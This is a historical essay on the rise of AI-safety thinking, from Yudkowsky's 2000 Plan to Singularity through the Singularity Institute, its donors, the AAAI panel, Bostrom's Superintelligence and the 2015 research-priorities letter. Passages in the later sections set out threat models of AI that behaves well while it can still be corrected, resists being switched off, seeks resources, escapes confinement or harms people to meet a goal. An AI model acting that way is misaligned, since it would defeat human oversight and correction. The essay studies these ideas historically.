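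Vinge had feared that a rival country would build the machine first, whereas Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. His case for hurrying depended on two predicted dates, which he called his best guesses. He allowed that both events might come later but argued that nobody could count on it. Neither happened on his schedule, and without a nanotechnology deadline, the Plan's case for building AI quickly rather than safely is much weaker.

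Under the programme, volunteers would first write an open-source framework for AI, as others had written the Linux operating system. Companies would use it to make software cheaper to write, and the industry that grew up around it would improve the framework. A project funded by a non-profit "Singularity Institute" would then use these tools to write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. The last version would run on rented supercomputers.

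Yudkowsky planned the project's publicity as carefully as its software. He wanted to reach rich believers in Silicon Valley and sympathetic programmers without attracting politicians or television programmes. He doubted that this low profile could last, because somebody else would spread the idea if he did not. He told readers to be ready to fight regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and mentioned Australia and China as places the project might move.

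Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would start the work, with $300,000 on hand to keep it going for three years. One prosperous reader could provide that, whereas Good had needed a funder with £100 million. Yudkowsky also needed somebody to run the institute, since he wanted to write the AI and was "extremely reluctant to play the part of 'founder'". He listed the qualities required, including charisma, energy and organisational talent, but noted that "Non-perfect candidates will be considered."

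Yudkowsky published a companion text, *The Singularitarian Principles*, on the same day. It resembles More's Extropian Principles in form, and together with the Plan it makes a complete manifesto. Four of the principles define a Singularitarian, and the rest are descriptive. An older definition had covered anyone who advocated the idea that a singularity would happen. Yudkowsky changed it to someone who acts to bring one about, and he graded the activity: 25 per cent for helping when a chance comes up, 50 for looking for chances and 80 for planning and creating them. He said the text was meant, among other things, to make the community more cohesive and "to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme".

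Much of the persuasion is moral. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye because he was working to stop all of it. He also tried to make it easy for readers to give money without becoming followers. In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a plan and Bob hires Carol. Each is using the others to reach their own goal, so Alice is not Bob's patron and Bob is not Carol's boss. He conceded that it remained to be seen how well this would work in practice.

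The Principles also contain a stronger form of the 1998 argument. Yudkowsky wrote that even if everyone knew superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this "Shiva-Singularity" might be "a goal that all of humanity could share", since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

### July 2000

Yudkowsky got his institute within seven months, and became one of its founders after all. The others were Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list, and Sabine Stoeckel, who married Atkins. Atkins and Stoeckel supplied the money. Timelines dates the founding to 27 July 2000, while some other accounts give 22 July.

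The archive is little help in dating the institute's founding. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, covers 1,633 messages. Several threads are about Yudkowsky's name, but no thread title contains the name of his institute. The time stamps in the index run from 1996 to 2036, evidently because some subscribers' computer clocks were set wrong.

Natasha Vita-More of the Extropy Institute asked whether the Singularity Institute would study the coming singularity and ways to deal with it, or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." His answer is preserved in a reply that Brian Atkins posted on 3 September.

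By then, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the Plan as obsolete. The institute no longer intended to work in the open, and it might not need an AI industry, because a private team could perhaps write the seed AI in three stages. In a note added to the Plan, he attributed the change largely to a better understanding of how to build such a program. The change reflected technical optimism rather than fear of the result. The institute later became known for warning about superintelligence, but at its founding it thought it had found a shorter route to building it.

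### From fast to friendly

The first signs of a change came in October 2000, when Yudkowsky told the Extropians that a donation to their institute could save more lives than one to the Red Cross. He supposed that the Extropy Institute would spend $1 million in its lifetime and raise the chance of a good singularity by 0.01 per cent. With six billion people alive, that would amount to 600,000 lives, or six for every ten dollars. Bringing the singularity forward by four days instead would also save 600,000 lives, at 150,000 deaths a day.

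Yudkowsky counted only people already alive, unlike Bostrom in "Astronomical Waste" three years later. He therefore valued a four-day speedup the same as a tiny gain in safety, and the calculation still gave him no reason to slow down.

Samantha Atkins, a software developer unrelated to Brian, objected that reaching the singularity might destroy billions of lives as easily as save them. Brian Atkins answered on 24 October that when Yudkowsky spoke of the singularity "he means a friendly one", but this did not settle how to achieve one.

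On the same day, Yudkowsky mentioned a "not-yet-published" section on Friendly AI in "Coding a Transhuman AI", his manual for building one. He had also given a talk on the subject at a Foresight gathering, with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in the audience. Minsky had suggested that an AI asked to prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent interference. Yudkowsky thought this showed that Minsky hadn't got very far and wrote him off "unless something new pops up". But Minsky's example resembles the one Bostrom chose in 2002 to introduce existential risk, and people can understand it without a theory of goal systems.

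Yudkowsky was more hopeful about Ben Goertzel, who expected an AI to become superhuman slowly while taking part in the human economy. He wanted to convince Goertzel that the change would probably be very rapid, or at least that designers should prepare for a rapid one. They were discussing this on SL4, a mailing list that began in February 2000. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of future technologies. The level was supposed to measure what a person could consider calmly, but Yudkowsky complained that most people used it for what fascinated them. SL4 subscribers argued about how to make an AI benevolent, whereas the Singularitarian charter had banned discussion of ethics.

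The documents changed quickly in spring 2001. The institute announced its tax-exempt status on 8 April, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, and began to accept donations. According to Timelines, version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI* appeared on 18 April. Yudkowsky revised the Principles, which he had said in October "need revision", the next day and the Plan on 25 April. These changes kept the Shiva-Singularity and probably added a passage saying that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be kind, but "with the invention of Friendly AI, things have gotten a bit more complicated".

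Guidelines on Friendly AI followed on 14 June, and version 1.0 of the treatise a day later. In the treatise's abstract, Yudkowsky separated the question of how to create a mind from the question of whether creating it would benefit the world. He had treated the two as one question in 1996. The Singularity Institute announced through Foresight Institute, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that it was also "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects", though its long-term purpose was still to bring about the singularity directly.

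So the concern with safety did not end the hurry to build AI. The institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had enough money. Yudkowsky later said Friendly AI had begun as a contingency plan, in case life had no objective meaning for a superintelligence to discover.

Its official purpose changed more slowly after that. In the tax filings that Timelines quotes, the mission for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file these forms after the year they cover, so the wording does not prove that the founders used "Friendly" in July 2000. In 2007 the institute added the aim of fostering a research community. By 2013 research came first on the list, and building an AI came last, to be done "as necessary". The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the focus on risk to 2005. That date is defensible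 for the organisation's priorities, but the idea appeared nearly five years earlier.

### Hibbard's criticism

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a critique of the institute's guidelines in 2003. He thought the institute's most serious mistake was neglecting politics. It relied on the skill and good intentions of AI researchers, while Hibbard wanted governments to regulate powerful AI so that it served everyone. He also objected on technical grounds, arguing that the guidelines gave no rigorous standard for the goals a self-improving machine could adopt, and that *Creating Friendly AI* defined friendliness in a way that only an already superintelligent machine could work out.

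In his best-known reply, Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and to reward them for producing it. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard thought this absurd because he was sure a superintelligence could tell a person from a picture.

The machine probably would see the difference between a smile and a happy person, but that doesn't guarantee it will care, since a machine rewarded for smiles may have learned to value the smile and not the happy person. Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point. His argument doesn't answer the political complaint, however, and the Plan's advice on evading regulation suggests that Hibbard had identified a real blind spot. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's page of notes, shows him still working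 on AI ethics and transparency in 2018.

### Money and disavowal

The institute's income depended on Brian and Sabine Atkins. On 7 November 2002 Brian told the Extropians that, for personal financial reasons, they could no longer support it. Yudkowsky followed with an appeal, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. His fellowship had paid $24,000 a year and free housing on the Atkinses' property, and another donor had provided enough for four more months. If nobody came forward, he would live on his savings and then look for a job. He had called foundations the best early prospect in the Plan, but now complained that most were run by committees "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He hoped for a small foundation or a single rich individual, which the institute eventually found.

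In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky recalled realising late in 2002 what his earlier designs would have done. He compared them to a gun he had intended to build, load and put to his own head. He had taken Friendly AI into account before then, he wrote, but had never felt that failure was really possible. He concluded that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code. By this account, the decisive change came about two years after the first messages on Friendly AI. But he was writing six years after the event, for readers he was teaching to admit mistakes, and his account is tidier than the messages.

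Yudkowsky later disowned nearly everything discussed here. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. On another page he extends this to 2002 and calls the material completely obsolete. Both dates cover *Creating Friendly AI*, which introduced his best-known idea, as well as the Plan and other texts that had ignored it. At least one reader disagreed and, in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, recommended the treatise to everyone for its many specific suggestions and described the removal of old essays as "brand control".

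### What the lists kept and lost

The list archives are good evidence of exactly what people wrote and when. Without them, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay would be the main source for what he believed in 1998, and nobody could show that he had foreseen human extinction and carried on regardless. The archives also show who was in contact with whom. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropians list, as Max More recalled in a comment published by Roots of Progress. SL4 subscribers held live chats on the Extropy Institute's server.

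Nobody archived the early Extropians list, which was open only to paying members. When Yudkowsky learned this in June 1999, he compared it to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The Singularitarian list was semi-confidential by design. Some surviving copies also differ from the originals. The SL4 archive's copy of the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) links to a web domain that the institute did not use until 2013, so somebody must have edited the text later.

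Counting messages in the archives can miss influential people, because silent readers leave almost no trace. Sabine Atkins, one of the institute's three founders, was already a director when she introduced herself to the Extropians in September 2000. She had subscribed to the list since the end of 1998 and had met her husband there, but apart from a few posts under her maiden name she had been "just a lurker".

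Memoirs can fill some of these gaps. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes how its writer found the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably through a technology news site, and then moved to SL4, where Yudkowsky's arguments eventually convinced him that advanced AI was dangerous by default. An archive can hardly show this kind of recruitment, though the writer says he is unsure of the dates and of who was on which list. He also remembers that most of the people who were convinced could do little to help.

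Other readers were put off. The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) describes a machine-learning researcher who had come across Yudkowsky's old call for "seed AI" programmers, concluded that a crank had written it, and distrusted everything connected with him, including effective altruism. People who react this way rarely join a mailing list to explain why.

The archive is weakest on the donation that made the institute possible. Brian Atkins was on the list where Yudkowsky announced the Plan in January 2000, and by the end of July he was helping to fund what it proposed. He may have been persuaded by the Plan, or may have already agreed with its aims and only needed to know how much it would cost.

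## What founders and donors say persuaded them, 2004 to 2014

### Thiel, the Summits and DeepMind

After Brian and Sabine Atkins withdrew, the Singularity Institute eventually found a rich donor in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel has publicly explained why he lost interest in the institute more fully than why he started giving.

Thiel's donations are better documented than his reasons for making them. According to Timelines, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006, less than a year after the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff. His notes (Karnofsky 2011) give its income over the previous year as $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000, or between a third and a half, came from Thiel. A 2018 Popular Science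 article, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, gives the Thiel Foundation's total as $1.6 million.

Thiel also helped the institute meet people. In 2006 he and Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute ran until 2012. The interviewer for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* first met Thiel at the launch party for the second Summit, which brought perhaps a hundred people from the technology world to his San Francisco townhouse. By 2011 the Summit was making a small profit. Many of its speakers did not endorse the institute's mission, so speaking there is poor evidence that someone supported it.

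Thiel gave his fullest account in a talk at the Oxford Union, part of which appears in the blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He recalled that around 2003 people thought AI was somewhat dangerous but still expected it to lead to a kind of utopia. He remembered the institute as wanting progress to go faster, with a little care. When he reconnected with its circle in 2015, it seemed to have become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" whose members wanted to slow AI down.

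The first part of this account fits the documents. When Thiel began giving, the institute's official purpose was still to build an AI. But he noticed the change late. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous and work against their mission. Thiel was their largest known donor that year. His talk was about technological stagnation, and a group of technologists losing their nerve suits that theme, so he may have remembered the contrast as sharper than it was.

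None of these accounts names a text that persuaded Thiel, and he may never have shared the institute's fears. When a student asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk, he answered that he was "super pro-technology" and compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* summarizes his view as being that AI risk was an issue but a very distant one. He told Fortune (*Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy*, 2014) that he looked for gifts that did some good and also drew attention to "a broader set of issues". A donor with that policy could support the institute because it made people think about the far future, without expecting its research to save lives.

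The most important investment to come out of the Summits went to DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 to build general AI. Few investors took general AI seriously at the time. Legg already knew the institute's circle, having worked for Ben Goertzel and posted on SL4. He has said that he became convinced around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that human-level AI was likely by the late 2020s. Unlike Bill Joy, whom the same book had alarmed, Legg went into the field.

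Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, partly in the hope of meeting Thiel. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them with him. Hassabis says that he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, which both men had played seriously, and that Thiel invited him back to pitch the company. Thiel's venture fund became its first large investor. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, also invested and served as a director, according to the speaker's biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020).

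Hassabis already wanted to build AI before he met Thiel, so the institute introduced the two men but did not persuade Hassabis to pursue AI. This complicates the claim that the early warnings made AI safer, because a charity worried about careless AI projects had helped the most ambitious one get started. Legg, at least, shared the worry. In a written interview for LessWrong in 2011, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century.

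### Essays in place of a manifesto

Nick Bostrom, himself a writer of the early texts, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It was part of a new university school endowed by James Martin, who had grown rich writing and lecturing about computers. Martin was funding research on the problems of the twenty-first century in general, so Bostrom did not have to persuade him of a particular view of AI. The institute's early staff also studied human enhancement and other kinds of catastrophe. Around the time the institute was founded, Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky was self-taught, and his earlier treatise had come out on his own institute's website. *Global Catastrophic Risks* brought his work to academic readers when Oxford University Press published it in 2008.

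Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote for the same blog, Overcoming Bias, which Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* correctly names Hanson as the founder, while Timelines credits Yudkowsky. An early copy of the site lists 21 contributors. Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hal Finney had all taken part in the Extropians mailing list, and they now wrote alongside economists and philosophers who had not.

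Yudkowsky posted almost daily for about two years, and readers came to call the essays "the Sequences". "The Plan to Singularity" had announced its conclusion at the start and asked for help, but on the blog he spent months on probability, evolution, the misuse of words and common errors of reasoning, and wrote about AI alongside these subjects. Readers who accepted that people wrongly imagine other minds as like their own had already accepted a premise of the argument that a superintelligence need not be kind. Readers also acquired a shared vocabulary, and those who argued well in the comments became known to one another.

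He had planned something like this for years. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he intended to write a book on rationality to attract talent. The essays were therefore partly meant to recruit people, although many read them for their own sake.

Unlike a manifesto, the blog also let readers watch someone competent disagree. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, in a long series of posts with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. Hanson ended up no more convinced than he had been in 1998, but readers who followed the debate and sided with Yudkowsky had at least seen the main objections.

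Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, in February 2009. For its first months the site barred discussion of the singularity and general AI, to keep newcomers focused on rationality. LessWrong was open to anyone who wanted to think more clearly, unlike his earlier Singularitarian list, which admitted only people who wanted to bring about a singularity. From February 2010 he reached an even wider audience with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which Harry applies scientific method to magic. The institute later asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of the institute, and four named the novel.

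Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, has written that he came across Good's 1965 paragraph on the intelligence explosion while reading LessWrong, and saw at once that it followed from things he already believed. This is the clearest recorded case of an early text leading to a career, though Good had written the paragraph forty-five years earlier and other essays had prepared Muehlhauser for it.

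LessWrong shared much of its audience with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Toby Ord, a philosopher with ties to Bostrom's institute, co-founded Giving What We Can, one of the movement's first organisations, in 2009. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. Effective altruists wanted an answer to where a donation would do the most good, and Bostrom's calculations about future lives gave them one. The institute's staff were more careful with those calculations than some of their supporters were. When Karnofsky told them in 2011 that he would not accept a tiny chance of an enormous benefit as a reason to give, they agreed and said that only other people made that argument on their behalf.

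This overlap makes it hard to say what persuaded a particular donor around 2013. The same person might have read the Sequences, heard Bostrom's argument from a friend and attended a meeting where both were taken for granted.

### What Tallinn read

Tallinn is the best documented case of a donor whom a text persuaded before he had met anyone involved. Popular Science describes the case in detail. In 2007, when he had money from Skype and no settled plans, he came across "Staring into the Singularity". He then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings from the internet and put them in order, and spent most of a year reading them. He e-mailed Yudkowsky, introducing himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype". They met at a bakery café in Millbrae, California, apparently in 2009, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave the institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more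 than $600,000, and Bostrom's institute more than $310,000.

Tallinn told the story a little differently in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018). Asked which arguments had persuaded him most, he named recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, and said he had read about it on Overcoming Bias. Both versions can be true if the old essay caught his attention and the blog convinced him, which is likely given what each contained. The essay urged speed, so it could excite a reader but gave no reason to make AI safe. Yudkowsky wrote it before he took up AI safety and had since disowned it, but it still brought the institute one of its most important donors.

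*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), a transcript of a call and the e-mails that followed, supports the blog's part in the story. Tallinn said that the Singularity Institute had been the first group to bring the problem to his attention, although he knew little about its research. In one e-mail he argued that a system that only answers questions could still be dangerous, and as an example he linked to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", which Yudkowsky had posted on Overcoming Bias in 2007. In that essay, a man asks a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the device blows up the building, which throws her clear. Tallinn evidently knew the essays well enough to argue from them seven years before the interviews in which he described reading them.

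Tallinn says he tested the ideas as he would test a program, by looking for bugs. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal and had found none. This was more effort than most donors make, but it was a weaker test than it sounds, because experts who thought the subject not worth their time were unlikely to have a rebuttal ready. Tallinn remarks that programmers learn humility because code they feel sure of so often fails when they run it, but an argument about future machines cannot be tested by running it.

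### A taxi in Copenhagen

*Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), published in *The New York Times* in January 2013, describes a taxi ride Huw Price shared with Tallinn in the summer of 2011, shortly before Price took up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge. Price asked what Tallinn was working on, and Tallinn replied that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had known about the intelligence explosion for some time, and knew that the idea came from Good, but had not acted on it. He had never met anyone who considered it so urgent, least of all a practical person with a successful career in software.

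Price already knew Martin Rees, the astronomer and Master of Trinity College, who had been warning about dangerous technology, especially biotechnology. Price decided to bring Rees and Tallinn together. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to thank him for Skype, which let them see their grandchildren. In 2012 the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with close to $200,000 from Tallinn.

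Price wrote this about eighteen months after the event, but other records support his account. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder heard Tallinn speak at a conference in Copenhagen on 30 August 2011 and reported the talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn's estimate in the taxi also matches what he told Karnofsky on a call in May, when he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI [artificial general intelligence] disaster in double digits".

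Tallinn later retold the episode to show how his reputation could help an argument. In his version, Price had heard the arguments "many times before" and took them seriously only when a practical software person did. In his own article, Price confirms the main point but says only that he had heard of the idea, so Tallinn's retelling slightly strengthens the contrast.

The argument was not new to people who followed the subject. A reader who posted *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* on LessWrong found nothing in Price's piece that the site had not already covered. The taxi ride with Tallinn persuaded Price that the subject deserved an institution, but it did not make him as pessimistic as Tallinn. In a later interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, in *Managing extreme technological risk*, Price roughly guessed that AI and synthetic biology each carried an existential risk of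 up to 10 per cent this century. He called himself an "enabler" who built academic communities and left the expertise to others.

The founders' aims also differed somewhat. Price and Rees were concerned with several technologies, while Tallinn told Popular Science that the centre's other subjects, such as climate change and nuclear war, were "really just gateway drugs" that might lead people to worry about AI.

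The Berggruen Institute's biographical page *Huw Price* attributes his interest in existential risk to "a chance encounter" with Tallinn. They shared a taxi by luck, but Tallinn was travelling the world to have conversations of this kind. Without Price, he might well have found another professor, but he is less likely to have found one who was on his way to Cambridge and already knew Rees. The conversation also depended on Yudkowsky's writing, since Tallinn would have had nothing urgent to tell Price if he had not spent a year reading it.

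### Listeners who were not convinced

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who were persuaded. The institute's survey of its 2013 donors excluded anyone who had read the Harry Potter novel but had not donated. Some who were not persuaded had heard the same argument from the same people, but records of them are scattered.

Like Price, Hossenfelder met the argument through Tallinn in Copenhagen. She thought he looked like a nice man and wished she had something intelligent to tell him. But she expected AI to take much longer than he did, and she thought truly intelligent machines would see the value of other life. She also doubted that human extinction mattered much if something cleverer took over. "Ok, I'm not taking this very seriously," she wrote. Tallinn's reputation did not persuade her, and unlike Price, she had no new job in which to do anything about the problem.

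A long conversation with Yudkowsky did not always persuade people as it had persuaded Tallinn. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed him in 2008 and admitted that it had gone badly. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan used Yudkowsky as an example of a smart person who believes preposterous things.

Karnofsky had told the institute's staff that a talk with Tallinn might help change his mind, but he remained unpersuaded after weeks of e-mail. In remarks quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy and human behaviour than about computer science. If he was right, Tallinn's standing as a programmer was a reason to listen to him but little evidence that the argument was sound.

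The exchange also shows how quickly a record can change, even when both people have notes and are acting in good faith. Two days after the call, Karnofsky noticed that Tallinn's edits had removed a remark, included in Karnofsky's own notes, about the importance of preventing an AI takeoff too fast for people to react to. Tallinn explained that he had rephrased the point to make it more precise. Thiel's account may be less reliable, because he was recalling events from twenty years earlier without notes.

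Dario Amodei, who had trained as a physicist and now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said he understood the case for caution but found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that most probably "these concepts just won't apply at all to what actually happens". He added that steps meant to defuse the bomb might even set it off. Five years later, after working on neural networks at Baidu and Google, he was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described faults that engineers could already study in such systems.

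## Statements by AI researchers, 2009 to 2017

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had already examined the argument and mostly rejected it by the time Amodei complained to Tallinn about vague concepts. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists 25 panel members, most of them well-known computer scientists. Their brief included Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

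Nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where molecular biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell, liked the comparison but did not want to overstate it. The biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

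Horvitz and Selman's interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel thought futurists and novelists focused on such outcomes and overlooked practical problems, such as privacy and criminals' use of AI. Its subgroup on these concerns suggested telling the public why scientists felt comfortable.

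The chairs did not explain the reasoning behind that comfort, so people who disagreed had few arguments to respond to. Not every member shared it. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup, thought that self-improving machines were inevitable and potentially very dangerous. The panel agreed that more research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Researchers could support that view without believing in an intelligence explosion, and six years later it became the basis of a letter that thousands of people signed.

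### An article and a book in 2014

In spring 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in the newspaper The Independent. Russell worked on AI, and the other three were physicists. Taking a new Johnny Depp film as their starting point, they warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They credited Good with the idea of repeated self-improvement and Vinge with the word "singularity".

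They compared the prospect of advanced AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply "OK, call us when you get here", they wrote, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. The comparison assumes that superior AI will arrive, and roughly when, which sceptics disputed. They ended by naming four non-profits that did serious research on the problem, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found, and asked readers only to consider what they themselves could do.

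Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press that summer, gave the argument at full length. It begins with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would be useful around the nest. One sparrow, to whom Bostrom dedicated the book, suggests learning how to tame owls first, but the others fly off to look for an owl egg.

The case depends on two claims about goals. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The second, which develops Omohundro's work on AI drives, is that most final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Vinge's story of the locked house had not explained why the prisoner would want to leave, and this second claim supplied a reason. Bostrom added that a machine with such goals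 would behave well while it was weak and people could still correct it, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. If one machine then improved quickly enough to overpower everyone else, people would have no chance to correct their mistake.

Much of the rest of the book deals with control. Bostrom divided the methods into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals, and he found weaknesses in both. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Yudkowsky had used a similar example against Hibbard. The argument is weaker if machines improve slowly, since people could then learn from early failures, or if they never pursue a single fixed goal. Bostrom warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong, and he avoided the confident predictions of dates that had embarrassed earlier writers.

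Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the subject. It reported a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to match people at most professions this century, but thought it very hard to predict when.

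Nate Soares, who took over as head of MIRI in June 2015, answered questions that month on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username So8res. He described a "huge wave of interest" since the book came out. He did not know whether it would last, and thought the outcome over the next five years could be anything from a passing fad to billions of dollars.

Many people who built AI systems were unimpressed by these warnings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Euronews (2015), wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were confusing real advances in narrow tasks with the far harder job of building a machine with its own intentions. Bostrom's argument does not depend on malevolence, since the machine in his example paralyses people's faces without being malevolent, but Brooks did disagree with him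 about how hard advanced AI would be to build. Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel, said in March 2015 that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference from 2 to 5 January 2015 at a hotel in San Juan. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped organise it and Tallinn paid for it, according to CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky's essays had already persuaded Tallinn about the problem that the professors met to discuss. The organisers admitted no reporters, and under the rules in Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission.

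*The Future of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists 77 participants. They included Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Hibbard; Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Francesca Rossi, the president of the field's main international conference; the three founders of DeepMind; and Google's general counsel. *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015) reported that Musk spoke on the Sunday about an intelligence explosion. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the meeting that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within their lifetimes and that it would not be under human control.

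Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, drafted an open letter and a longer list of research priorities, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its year, that "essentially everyone had signed" by the end of the conference. The Future of Life Institute's website now dates the letter to 28 October 2015. This is wrong, because Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and newspapers covered it that week.

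### The text of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has fifteen sentences in four paragraphs, the first of which covers the history of AI research. Its opening sentence describes twenty years of work on "intelligent agents", meaning systems that perceive and act. The second sentence informally defines intelligence as "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences", which involves neither consciousness nor malice. The third describes AI's growing links with statistics and other fields, and the fourth lists successes such as speech recognition and machine translation. The paragraph does not mention Good or Vinge, and an AI researcher would find its summary of the field flattering.

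The second paragraph begins with the claim that once a technique is good enough to sell, small improvements are worth large sums and attract more investment. It then describes a "broad consensus" that research is "progressing steadily", which suggests gradual progress rather than an intelligence explosion. The third sentence is about benefits and comes mostly from the 2014 article. Danger first appears in the fourth sentence, as "potential pitfalls", a term broad enough to cover both a breach of privacy and human extinction.

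The changes from the newspaper article show how carefully the drafters had lowered the temperature.

| Subject | Article, 2014 | Letter, January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | "IT arms race" | "virtuous cycle" |
| What AI might eradicate | "war, disease, and poverty" | "disease and poverty" |
| Danger | Success "might also be the last" event in history | "potential pitfalls" |
| Long-term control | "whether it can be controlled at all" | Not mentioned |

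In the third paragraph, the drafters ask for research "not only" on making AI more capable "but also" on making it more beneficial, so nobody has to give up existing work. They cite the AAAI panel as a precedent, without mentioning its doubts. Their most ambitious claim is that such research is "a significant expansion of the field of AI itself", which had mostly produced techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". The drafters wanted engineers to study the purpose of their work, whereas Bill Joy had wanted them to judge it and, if necessary, stop.

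The next sentence recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and explains the phrase: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An engineer could take this to mean fewer bugs, while Yudkowsky could take it as a one-line summary of Friendly AI. The paragraph's last three sentences introduce the attached document, describe the research as interdisciplinary, and list the fields it needs, from law to computer security.

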